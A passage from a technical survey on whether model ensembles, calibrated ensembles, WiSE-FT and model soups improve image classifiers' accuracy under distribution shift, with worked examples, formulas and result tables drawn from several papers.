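The factor is the same for every classifier only if the original noise was equally strong in all directions. Otherwise, two classifiers with equal ordinary accuracy can react very differently. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. Both are equally informative, but added noise of variance 1 swamps the second:

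| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | With added noise | With both variances doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 84.1% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Feature 2 only | 84.1% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Average of their logits | 92.1% | 57.8% | 84.1% |

Doubling both variances keeps the shape of the noise, so the classifiers stay on one line, whereas the added noise separates them. Averaging then raises ordinary accuracy by eight points but yields only 58% on noisy inputs, seven points below the members' mean, because the ensemble relies on the fragile feature as much as on the sturdy one. In this setting, a penalty on large weights helps under shift because it discourages the large weight that the fragile feature needs. The model is also consistent with the tighter line that Miller and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 with covariance-matched noise.

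### Whether averaging keeps a model closer to the line

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the same Gaussian model to argue that ensembles have an advantage under shift. Their proposition is that an ensemble lies at least as close to the line as its members on average, which they present as a smaller gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy. But the distance they measure is also positive for a classifier above the line, which loses effective robustness as it moves closer.

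The proof also assumes that the members' weights have similar lengths and point in nearly the same direction. These assumptions appear in the appendix but not in the proposition. Linear classifiers whose weights point in the same direction give the same answers, so averaging them would hardly change those answers.

Without the second assumption, the proposition can fail. For example, two members could have weights (1, 1, 0.5) and (1, −1, 0.5), with Δ pointing along the third axis. Each member's cosine with Δ is 0.33. Averaging cancels the second weight, on which the members differ, but keeps their shared component along Δ. The average is (1, 0, 0.5), whose cosine with Δ is 0.45, so the ensemble is further from the line than either member.

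Averaging can have no general advantage of this kind if Δ is equally likely to point in any direction, as in the original model, because the expected distance from the line is then the same for every linear classifier, including the ensemble. If averaging moves a model closer to the line for some shifts, it must move the model further away for others.

### Similar mistakes as the source of the trend

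In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) explain the linear trend without assuming normal distributions or linear classifiers. They start from the observation that image classifiers tend to succeed and fail on the same images. On ImageNet, two models are both right or both wrong about 25 percentage points more often than if their mistakes were independent.

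In the extreme case, the models are ordered, meaning a more accurate model gets right every image that a less accurate one does. Suppose three ordered models score 60%, 70% and 80%. All three are right on 60% of the images, only the better two on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. If the shift scales both 10% groups by the same factor, the three models stay on a line. If the groups instead become 12% and 8% of the images, the middle model lies two points above the line through the other two.

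Mania and Sra therefore need two conditions: the models must be nearly ordered, and the shift must not change the sizes of such groups too much. They give examples in which one condition fails:

- With ordered models but a drastic shift, the two 10% groups could become 40% and 0%. Accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90% would put the middle model 20 points above the line.
- With a mild shift but independent mistakes, models that score 60%, 70% and 80% could score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% under shift. The middle model is then 16.3 points below the line. If the models were ordered, it could be at most 5.5 points away under the same limits on the shift.

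Real models come fairly close to being ordered. Mania and Sra compared every pair among 66 ImageNet models and measured how often only the less accurate model was right. This happened on fewer than 9% of the images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for 76% of the pairs. Using the 5% figure and the measured differences between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, they calculated that models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% would lie within 4.2 points of a suitable line.

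The 66 models were within one point of a line fitted on probit axes, which is closer than the theory requires. The bound allows an ensemble to beat the trend by a few points, which is more than averaging usually gains in total. For CIFAR-10.1, the measured changes in group sizes are large enough to make the guarantee weak.

The argument extends to ensembles. An average of similar networks is usually right where most of its members are right and seldom right where all of them are wrong, so it should fall a little above its members in the ordering. Mania and Sra suggest that a model can leave the line if its mistakes differ from those of earlier models, and they guess that CLIP's do. Averaging ordinary ImageNet networks is unlikely to produce such mistakes. Mania and Sra explain the line by the similarity of image classifiers, but they don't know why the classifiers are so similar.

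### Random-feature models

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, compare averaging with enlarging directly. They study random-feature models, which resemble neural networks in which only the last layer learns. Such a model computes *D* random features φ(ω, *x*) of the input and learns how to weight them:

$$h(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\theta_j\,\phi(\omega_j,x).$$

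The model is overparameterised if it has more features than training examples, which lets it fit every example exactly. Training finds the exact fit with the smallest weights. Each ensemble member has its own random features but learns from the same data, much as members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seed.

As *D* grows, random differences between models disappear and the prediction settles on a fixed value. Dern and colleagues state that an infinite ensemble of finite overparameterised models gives exactly the same prediction as one infinitely wide model. The result applies to each input separately, so it would hold under any shift. Earlier proofs assumed normally distributed features, and Dern and colleagues set out to cover a much broader class of features.

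For that broader class, exact equality does not always hold. In a small example, there is one training input with target 1, and each model has two features. Each feature is either 1 on the training input and 0 on the test input, or 2 on both, with equal probability. On the test input, a model with two features of the first kind predicts 0, a model with two of the second kind predicts 1, and a model with one of each predicts 0.8. Half of all models are mixed, so the infinite ensemble predicts 0.65, while the infinitely wide model predicts 0.8. The difference shrinks as the members get wider, to about 0.002 with 100 features. In a simulation with 10,000 models trained on six points, Dern and colleagues saw no visible difference. The equivalence therefore seems to be a good approximation for wide members.

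Real ensembles are finite, so Dern and colleagues also compare *M* models of *D* features each with one model of *MD* features. Averaging *M* models divides the random variance of the prediction by *M*, and making one model *M* times wider does roughly the same. With normally distributed features and *N* training examples, a single model's variance is proportional to 1/(*D* − *N* − 1). For 100 training examples, an ensemble of four 200-feature models therefore has about 1.8 times the variance of one 800-feature model. If each member has 2,000 features, the ensemble's variance is only 4% higher than that of one 8,000-feature model. Averaging and enlarging are therefore nearly interchangeable only when each member has far more features than there are training examples.

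The comparison changes for models that have fewer features than training examples and so generally can't fit the training data exactly. Averaging many of these models acts similarly to a penalty on large weights, whose strength depends on the models' width.

The theory also implies that if the average prediction is close to that of a very wide model, the variance between members measures how far a typical member's prediction is from the wide model's. Members should then disagree most on images where enlarging the model would change its prediction most. This fits Abe and colleagues' finding that an ensemble and a wider network improve on largely the same images.

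Dern and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict California house prices from 12,000 examples. Ensembles came closer to a large single network once their members were overparameterised, though the change was more gradual than for random-feature models. Ensembles and single networks with the same total number of parameters had similar errors.

Unlike models with fixed random features, image classifiers learn their features during training. A wider network may learn different features from a narrow one, which the random-feature theory can't describe. The theory also doesn't cover ensembles that mix architectures or training data. For ensembles of large, identically trained networks, the theory makes the observed similarity to a bigger network less surprising, but it doesn't prove that they must stay on the trend.

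## Ensembles on tasks with misleading features

Averaging several networks and training a larger one both tend to raise accuracy on the ordinary test set, but a model can also gain accuracy there by relying more on a misleading feature, such as a background that predicts the label in the training data but not under shift. A model that improves this way can do worse on the shifted test set.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. Researchers trained a model to detect collapsed lungs, but many of the training images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. The model learned to use the tube as a cue, so it can miss the condition in untreated patients.

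Suppose, to put invented figures on this case, that judging by the lung gives the right answer for 80% of patients everywhere. Judging by the tube is right for 95% of patients in the ordinary test set. In a shifted test set where nobody has a tube yet and half the patients have a collapsed lung, it is right for only 50%. Models that judge different shares of patients by the tube then form a falling line:

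| Patients judged by the tube | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 65% |
| 100% | 95% | 50% |

Each extra point of ordinary accuracy comes with a two-point drop in accuracy under shift. Averaging could lower an ensemble's accuracy under shift by making its predictions follow the tube more consistently, or raise it by weakening the tube's influence.

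### Whether common benchmarks test for misleading features

Most image benchmarks show a rising trend instead. Salaudeen and colleagues argue in their paper on misspecified benchmarks that this happens because the misleading features stay useful under the shifts in most of these benchmarks. If cows stand on grass in both test sets, a model that recognises cows by the grass does well on both.

They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on misleading features, and show that the rising trend disappears when these conditions hold. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) describe one such condition in words in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. The misleading feature's relation to the label must reverse under shift, or the feature must become much weaker relative to the noise. Most of the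 leading datasets they examined still had a rising trend. They suggest finding better ones by looking for external events that change the data, such as a pandemic.

If they are right, the finding that standard ensembles stay on the trend applies more narrowly. It is based mainly on shifts with a clear rising trend, so it is little evidence about ensembles on tasks where a cue reverses.

According to Stanford HAI, the researchers recommend prioritizing benchmarks without the rising trend. But the lack of a trend doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for misleading features, because a test set with many near-copies of a few images, as in Camelyon17, can also weaken the trend. Proving that requires separate evidence that a cue predicts the label in training and fails under shift.

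According to Salaudeen and colleagues, Wenzel and colleagues take the opposing view that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps on the shifted data as a whole. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a bias can persist in both training and test data. For example, a link between gender and occupation may help a model on average while causing errors for those who don't fit it. The two sides disagree partly about whether "misleading" should mean misleading on average or for some group.

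Their search for groups of shifted images with a falling trend supports the reply, and two controls make it more convincing:

- The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero between ordinary and shifted accuracy, so the falling trend is not just a result of difficult or mislabelled images.
- On the chest X-rays, the falling trend remained when they chose the images with some families of architectures and checked the result on others, though its strength changed.

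It is harder to tell which cues are responsible. The selected wildlife photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest looked more like the training data, with centred bobcats in daylight. When the researchers had language models describe the differences, the results were inconsistent.

### How wrong labels can reverse the trend

Wrong labels in the training data can make a model rely more on features that fail under shift. Sanyal and colleagues distinguish signal features, which determine the correct label, from nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. A model that fits every training example must also reproduce the wrong labels. It can't predict those from the signal features, so it memorises them using nuisance features.

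The memorised details may do little harm on ordinary test images, because their effects are random and mostly cancel. A shift can make them all push in the same direction. Take an invented linear classifier that gives weight 1 to a signal feature and 0.05 to each of 100 nuisance features. For an image with a signal of 1, the score is about 1, and any positive score gives the correct answer. If the nuisance features vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.32, they change the score by only

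$$0.05\times 0.32\times\sqrt{100}=0.16$$

in a typical case. But if a shift lowers each of them by 0.25, the score falls by

$$0.05\times 0.25\times 100=1.25,$$

and the answer is usually wrong.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. It assumes that the signal features alone could separate the classes perfectly and that the shift changes only the nuisance features, each independently of the others. It also needs three conditions on the trained classifier:

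- Each of the *k* nuisance features that the classifier uses has a weight of at least τ and at most *M* in size.
- The shift tends to push against these weights. The strength of this push, averaged over the features in proportion to their weights, is at least γ.
- The classifier's scores for the images in question are at most *C*, which must be smaller than τγ*k*. Otherwise the push may not be enough to change the answer.

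The probability that the shift turns a positive score negative is then at least

$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right),$$

where σ measures how much the shift varies from image to image. As *k* grows, this probability approaches 1. If only some images have low enough scores, a related result applies to that fraction of the data.

They tested the result in a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels. More training data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift. With correct labels, more data raised both. However, the simulated shift was unusually harmful because they set its direction against each trained classifier's own weights, whereas a normal benchmark tests all models on the same shifted images. When they turned the shift away from the worst direction, more data still lowered accuracy under shift up to an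 angle of about 45 degrees, after which the trend gradually reversed.

The experiments on images don't have this problem. In one, Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks to sort satellite images into five classes. For 90% of the training images, the region of the world matched the class according to a fixed pairing. They introduced label noise with a probability of 0.5 and compared three situations:

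| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Trend between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | perfect | rising |
| Noisy | perfect | falling |
| Noisy | imperfect | rising, but weaker |

The imperfect fits came from stopping training early, penalising large weights more strongly or using narrower networks. The falling trend therefore appeared only when some labels were wrong and the model had memorised them. Further experiments indicated that the misleading cue was also necessary. Results were similar on coloured handwritten digits, where the trend was rising with little label noise and falling with more.

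Sanyal and colleagues didn't test ensembles, but the linear example suggests that averaging members' scores can help only if a shift affects the members differently. An ensemble that averages its members' scores also averages the changes in those scores, so a shift that lowers every member's score by 1.25 lowers the ensemble's score by 1.25 too.

### Members that rely on different cues

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, develop a theory of how such differences help. In their introductory example, two models classify dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other the fur. In the training data, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The models then see a dog with brown fur standing on grass:

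| | Dog | Cow | Camel | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | cow |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | camel |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | dog |

The average is right even though both models are wrong, because the shape supports the correct class in both models, while their other cues support different wrong classes. If both had used the background, each would have given "cow" a score of 0.6, and the average would also have been 0.6.

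In the full theory, every feature acts like a vote for one of three classes. Reliable features always vote for the correct class. Under shift, each misleading feature votes for a random class with probability *p* and for the correct class otherwise, so it votes for any given wrong class with probability *q* = *p*/3. The model predicts the class with the most votes, and a small amount of noise breaks ties.

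Suppose each member uses two reliable features and three misleading ones. A member can go wrong in two ways:

- All three misleading features vote for the same wrong class. This has a probability of 2*q*³.
- Two vote for one wrong class and the third for the other, which leaves a two-all tie with the correct class. This has a probability of 6*q*³, and half of the ties end in a wrong answer.

The member's error rate is therefore 5*q*³. If a second member uses five different features, the ensemble has four reliable votes and six misleading ones, and its error rate is

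$$6q^5+17q^6.$$

With *p* = 0.9, this gives an accuracy of 86.5% for each member and 97.3% for the ensemble. Lin and colleagues print a lower error rate for the members, *p*³/9 instead of 5*p*³/27, but this appears to be a mistake, since their formula for the ensemble matches the calculation above. Correcting it increases the gain from averaging.

The same calculation shows which differences between the members matter:

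| Features the two members share | Accuracy of each member | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 97.3% |
| Only the reliable features | 86.5% | 97.3% |
| Only the misleading features | 86.5% | 86.5% |

If the members share their misleading features, each of those features counts twice in the ensemble. The four reliable votes are then no more likely to outvote the misleading ones than the two reliable votes in a single member, so averaging doesn't improve accuracy. In this model, the entire benefit of averaging comes from the members having different misleading features.

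Averaging can also reduce accuracy if one member is much weaker. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a good model has five reliable features and a second model has none, and their ensemble does worse than the good model alone.

In the theory, all models have close to 100% ordinary accuracy, because every feature predicts the label in the training data. The ensemble therefore improves accuracy under shift without improving ordinary accuracy. But a single model that used all ten features would also score 97.3% under shift. The ensemble's advantage comes from using more features, and the theory doesn't rule out a larger single network learning them too.

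Lin and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of every patch predicted the digit. They trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged their outputs:

| Strength of the shift (*p*) | Network 1 | Network 2 | Ensemble | Gain over the better network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.6% | 6.9 points |
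| 0.80 | 48.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% | 6.0 points |
| 0.90 | 26.0% | 26.6% | 29.3% | 2.7 points |

Each network had learned only some of the 32 cues, and the ensemble used more of them. In a version with a single colour cue, both networks learned that cue, and averaging helped little. Different random seeds are therefore enough to make members rely on different cues if the training data contain several.

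### Digits on photographs

The number of available cues also changed the result in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Hidayat, 2026). Hidayat pasted black handwritten digits onto CIFAR-10 photographs. In training, each digit had its own set of *N* photographs, with *N* ranging from 1 to 64, so a network could identify the digit by recognising the background. This shortcut became harder to learn as the number of photographs per digit increased.

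One of the two shifted test sets used the same background photographs but swapped them between digits, which made the backgrounds misleading. The other used new photographs, which gave no clue to the digit but were also unfamiliar. The main experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 62,000 weights, and ensembles of up to eight networks.

| Shifted test | Photographs per digit | One network | Ensemble of eight | Gain |
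|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% | 4.6 points |
| Swapped | 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% | 17.1 points |
| New | 4 | 45.7% | 67.6% | 21.9 points |

The figures are averages over 20 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.1-point gain is wide, from 8.4 to 26.8 points.

On the swapped test, ensembles gained most when each digit had eight photographs. With very few photographs, nearly every prediction followed the background, so averaging didn't help. With 32 or more, single networks already scored above 91% and had little left to gain. In between, the accuracy of small ensembles depended most on which networks they contained. This suggests that some training runs relied on the background more than others, and averaging should help when networks differ in this way.

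Hidayat also measured how often the prediction matched the digit paired with the background in training. With eight photographs per digit, this rate fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for the ensemble. The ensemble's rate and its 88.4% accuracy add up to more than 100%, so the swap must have left some digits on their own backgrounds, where a correct answer also counts as following the background. The ensemble followed a misleading background on at most 11.6% of the images, its total error rate.

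The gain from ensembling depended heavily on the training loss. The networks in the table were trained with squared error. With cross-entropy, which is more common for classifiers, the reported differences imply that a single network scored 38.2% on the swapped test with eight photographs per digit, and the ensemble scored 37.3%. The largest gain with cross-entropy was 5.3 points, with 16 photographs per digit. It is therefore risky to expect a 17-point gain from an ordinary image classifier, even on a similar task.

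### When a large gain counts as effective robustness

A 17-point gain under shift is a gain in relative robustness. Whether the ensemble is also effectively robust depends on the trend among single models on the same task.

How much of the ensemble's gain counts as effective robustness depends on the ordinary accuracy of Hidayat's networks, which the thesis only plots and describes as high throughout. Accuracy under shift rose from 71.3% to 88.4%, a gain of 1.12 logits, which is the same as a rise from 97% to 99%. If ordinary accuracy had risen from 97% to 99% and the trend had a slope of 1, the trend would predict the full 17-point gain. If ordinary accuracy had stayed the same, the trend would predict no gain, and all 17 points would count as effective robustness.

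Hidayat's results don't fit such a trend, and those for the other networks in the thesis suggest that it might be a poor guide. On the swapped test with eight photographs per digit, two larger networks scored only 13.0% and 26.6%, compared with 71.3% for the small one. However, the thesis includes only those runs of the larger networks that reached at least 90% ordinary accuracy. Testing for a trend would require many single networks of different sizes, all trained with the same number of photographs per digit, because each number creates a different task.

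Teney and colleagues found on several real datasets that the trend can also slope downward, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under shift. Suppose a single network for detecting collapsed lungs scores 87.5% on the ordinary test and 65% under shift, as in the invented example, and an ensemble scores 90% and 65%. On the falling line, 90% ordinary accuracy corresponds to 60% under shift, so the ensemble has an effective robustness of 5 points, although averaging brought no gain under shift. An ensemble that scored 90% and 60% would lie on the line, although it would be 5 points less accurate under shift than the single network.

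Where single models show no clear trend, one can still compare the ensemble with single networks of similar ordinary accuracy or size. In one comparison, Hidayat tested an ensemble of two networks with 349,000 weights in total against a single network with 369,000. On the swapped test with 16 photographs per digit, the single network was 25.4 points more accurate. The size of this difference is uncertain because the confidence interval runs from 7.4 to 42.5 points and the comparison leaves out several runs with low ordinary accuracy.

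## Ensembles of models that differ in robustness

Most of the ensembles so far, including the mixed ones of Abe and colleagues, combined networks that lay near the linear trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy. A zero-shot CLIP model lies well above the trend, probably because of its training images, but a model fine-tuned on ImageNet is more accurate on ordinary photographs. Averaging the two might combine the fine-tuned model's accuracy with the zero-shot model's robustness, or it might give something in between.

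### How fine-tuning removes effective robustness

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned pre-trained networks on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on the original and shifted test sets after every epoch. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 peaked partway through fine-tuning and vanished by the end. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point.

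Accuracy under shift kept rising while this happened, but by less than the trend predicts. For ImageNetV2, their trend line is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=0.9225\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1)-0.4896.$$

A hypothetical network might score 70% on ImageNet and 62% on ImageNetV2 halfway through fine-tuning, then 85% and 75% at the end. The line predicts ImageNetV2 accuracies of 57.2% and 75.2% at those two points, so the network's effective robustness falls from +4.8 points to −0.2 even though its ImageNetV2 accuracy rises by 13 points.

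The loss is only partial on some shifts. A large network pre-trained on JFT ended up on the trend for ImageNetV2 but stayed above it on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Andreassen and colleagues don't know why these shifts differ.

The peak was generally higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pre-training sets. For one network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, it rose with the number of JFT images up to 32 million and then levelled off. Extra training on ordinary ImageNet, after pre-training on its larger version and before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, lowered the peak by about a point.

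These networks also make unusual mistakes when they are most robust. Every standard ImageNet model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the test images. The best network above the trend got 237 of these images right, about a tenth, and they came from 198 classes. This fits Mania and Sra's account that the trend arises because models tend to succeed and fail on the same images. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that such networks would be valuable in ensembles.

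They also tried to keep the robustness within a single network:

- They mixed ImageNet images back in while fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Without this, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With it, the network kept 63%, but no more effective robustness.
- They kept ImageNet's 1,000 labels as the output and mapped CIFAR-10's classes onto them, which made no significant difference.
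- They gradually removed the easy training images. Training only on hard images had raised effective robustness at the cost of ordinary accuracy, but no schedule achieved both.

### Calibrating two models and averaging them

An ensemble can avoid the problem by keeping the robust model as it is and adding a standard one. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) do this in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*. Their "robust" model comes from any method that improves accuracy under shift, usually at some cost in ordinary accuracy. Some of their robust models are zero-shot CLIP models, while others are pre-trained networks in which only the last layer has learned the new task. The procedure needs no shifted data:

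1. Set aside some labelled in-distribution images (they used 500).
2. Divide each model's raw scores by a number *T*, its temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Choose *T* so that the model's average confidence on these images equals its accuracy.
3. Average the two models' probabilities.

In symbols, the prediction is

$$p(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_{\text{std}}(x)}{T_{\text{std}}}\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_{\text{rob}}(x)}{T_{\text{rob}}}\right).$$

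Calibration matters because an overconfident model can dominate the average. Suppose there are two classes, and the standard model gives the wrong one a probability of 0.99 while the robust model gives it 0.20. The average is 0.595, so the ensemble is wrong. If calibration gives the standard model a temperature of 4, its 0.99 becomes 0.76, the average drops to 0.48, and the ensemble is right. Two copies of one architecture tend to be overconfident to a similar degree, so calibration does little for the accuracy of an ordinary deep ensemble.

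These are results for five of the datasets and the average for all eleven natural shifts. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy and then accuracy under shift:

| Dataset | Shift | Standard | Robust | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | new subtypes of 30 categories | 93.6 / 60.7 | 90.7 / 63.2 | 93.7 / 64.7 |
| Living-17 | new kinds of animal | 96.9 / 77.7 | 97.0 / 82.2 | 97.2 / 82.2 |
| Cropland | satellite images of other US states | 95.3 / 85.6 | 95.1 / 89.8 | 95.6 / 91.3 |
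| Landcover | satellite time series from Africa | 76.9 / 55.7 | 72.7 / 60.4 | 77.2 / 60.8 |
| CelebA | faces of people wearing hats | 90.4 / 74.5 | 94.5 / 76.3 | 94.5 / 77.6 |
| All eleven shifts | | 88.7 / 65.2 | 86.8 / 72.3 | 90.3 / 74.5 |

On average, the ensemble scored higher than both members on both tests. The other six shifts are three versions of ImageNet, wildlife photos from new cameras, photographs for a model trained on sketches (DomainNet), and a second collection of images showing the kinds of object in CIFAR-10 (STL-10). For the STL-10 shift, the ensemble scored 97.2% and 87.3% on the two tests, while the robust model scored 92.0% and 85.1%.

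A control experiment on six datasets shows what the robust member contributes. Kumar and colleagues also averaged two standard models and two robust ones, all calibrated:

| Ensemble | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard models | 90.7% | 68.8% |
| Two robust models | 89.7% | 76.2% |
| One of each | 91.8% | 76.5% |

Under shift, the mixed ensemble was barely more accurate than an ensemble of two robust models. Its main advantage was two points of accuracy on unshifted images. An ensemble of two standard models was almost eight points less accurate than the mixed ensemble under shift, so averaging alone did not provide the benefit of including a robust model.

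Calibration raised accuracy under shift from 73.1% to 74.7% over all 14 datasets in the study, three of which have misleading features that reverse. Accuracy rose from 78.7% to 86.1% on DomainNet but by only 0.1 points on Entity-30. Using the held-out images instead to choose the ensemble weights that maximise ordinary accuracy gave only 72.1%, because accuracy on ordinary images doesn't indicate how much the robust model will help under shift. On ImageNet-R, weights chosen this way gave 64.7%, while a plain average of the two models' probabilities gave 77.5%.

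### When the combination should work

Kumar and colleagues explain the results with a model in which the two members use different evidence. Let *s* and *r* be the outputs of the standard and the robust model. If the outputs are independent once the class *y* is known, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y\mid s,r)\propto\frac{P(y\mid s)\,P(y\mid r)}{P(y)}.$$

With equally common classes and calibrated models, the best possible combination multiplies the two probabilities, which is the same as adding the logits. If two models give the correct one of two classes 0.8 and 0.7, the odds of 4 and 2.33 multiply to 9.33, or a probability of 0.90. (In the experiments they averaged probabilities instead, because this was slightly more reliable under shift.)

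What happens under shift depends on the features that only the standard model uses:

- If these features disappear, the standard model has no preference between the classes and the ensemble gives the robust model's answer.
- If the shift weakens both models' evidence by the same factor, adding the logits remains the best combination.
- If the features now point to the wrong class, the ensemble's accuracy falls between those of its members.

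Results on the three datasets with reversed features match the last prediction. One is Waterbirds, whose training images show water birds mostly on water, and the other two are text tasks. Judging from the published averages, the ensemble scored about 75% on the hardest groups in these datasets, compared with 61% for the standard models and 83% for the robust ones. The robust model alone is therefore the better choice when a cue is expected to reverse.

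The members don't have to be calibrated under shift for the ensemble to help, and they usually weren't. On Landcover's African data, the standard model had an average confidence of 72% and an accuracy of 56%, while the robust model had 66% and 60%. The ensemble slightly outperformed both, even though the less accurate model was more confident.

### WiSE-FT

A calibrated ensemble has to run two models on every image. WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning, avoids this by averaging the models' parameters. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. If θ₀ are the weights of a zero-shot model and θ₁ its weights after fine-tuning, the merged model is

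$$f\big(x,\,(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1\big),$$

where α runs from 0 to 1. Averaging the predictions would instead give

$$(1-\alpha)\,f(x,\theta_0)+\alpha\,f(x,\theta_1).$$

Merging the weights of separately trained networks usually fails, but it works here because one network was trained starting from the other's weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

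The results for CLIP's ViT-L/14 are:

| Weight on the fine-tuned model (α) | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6% | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 77.5% | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 79.5% | 76.9% |
| 0.75 | 87.0% | 78.8% | 74.1% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 76.8% | 68.6% |

Fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by almost ten points but lowered average accuracy on five distribution shifts (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A) by almost five. An equal mix of the original and fine-tuned models did better than either model alone on ImageNet and on each of the five shifts.

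Three other pre-trained models gave mostly similar results. ALIGN and BASIC-L learned from images with captions, as CLIP did, and the ViT-H learned from JFT's labels. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy and then the average over the five shifts:

| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
| ViT-H | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
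| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |

For BASIC-L, the equal mix was slightly worse under shift than the zero-shot model, and the best average (85.0%) came with α between 0.1 and 0.2. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. Kumar and colleagues object that learning the right mix may require shifted data, which is often unavailable.

According to Wortsman and colleagues, averaging predictions gives similar results to averaging weights in this setting but takes twice the computation. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the two methods are identical, because the output is linear in that layer's weights. With last-layer fine-tuning, an equal mix of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models scored 83.7% on ImageNet and 75.9% under shift, compared with 76.6% and 73.4% for the zero-shot model and 85.2% and 72.6% for the fine-tuned one.

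This simpler case also shows how one average can suit both ImageNet and shifted images. The classifier with the larger gap between its top two scores had more influence on the average, and this was the fine-tuned classifier on ImageNet and the zero-shot classifier under shift. When the two disagreed, the ensemble gave the zero-shot answer more often than the fine-tuned one on every shift except ImageNetV2, the shift most like ImageNet.

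An advantage of averaging predictions is that the members can have different architectures. Wortsman and colleagues combined zero-shot CLIP with an unrelated EfficientNet-B6. The EfficientNet alone scored 86.5% on ImageNet and 62.3% under shift. An equally weighted ensemble of the two scored 86.2% on ImageNet and 75.9% under shift, better under shift than either member.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies WiSE-FT to language models by averaging the weights of an early and a late version of a model from the same fine-tuning run. The goal is to combine the early version's more varied answers with the late version's higher first-attempt accuracy, not to handle distribution shift.

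### Model soups and moving averages

WiSE-FT merges a model with its own starting point. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) merge many models that they fine-tuned from the same starting point with different settings:

$$\theta_{\text{soup}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i.$$

A uniform soup includes every model. A greedy soup is built by trying the models in order, from the most to the least accurate on held-out ImageNet images, and keeping each one only if the soup's accuracy on those images doesn't fall. Of 72 models fine-tuned from CLIP's ViT-B/32, the greedy soup included 5. Of 58 fine-tuned from ViT-G, a much larger network pre-trained on three billion JFT images, it included 14.

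| Start | Method | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| CLIP | Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| CLIP | Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| CLIP | Predictions of all models averaged | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| CLIP | Greedy choice, predictions averaged | 81.90% | 49.44% |
| ViT-G | Best single model on held-out images | 90.72% | 84.38% |
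| ViT-G | Greedy soup | 90.94% | 85.02% |
| ViT-G | Greedy choice, predictions averaged | 90.93% | 84.33% |

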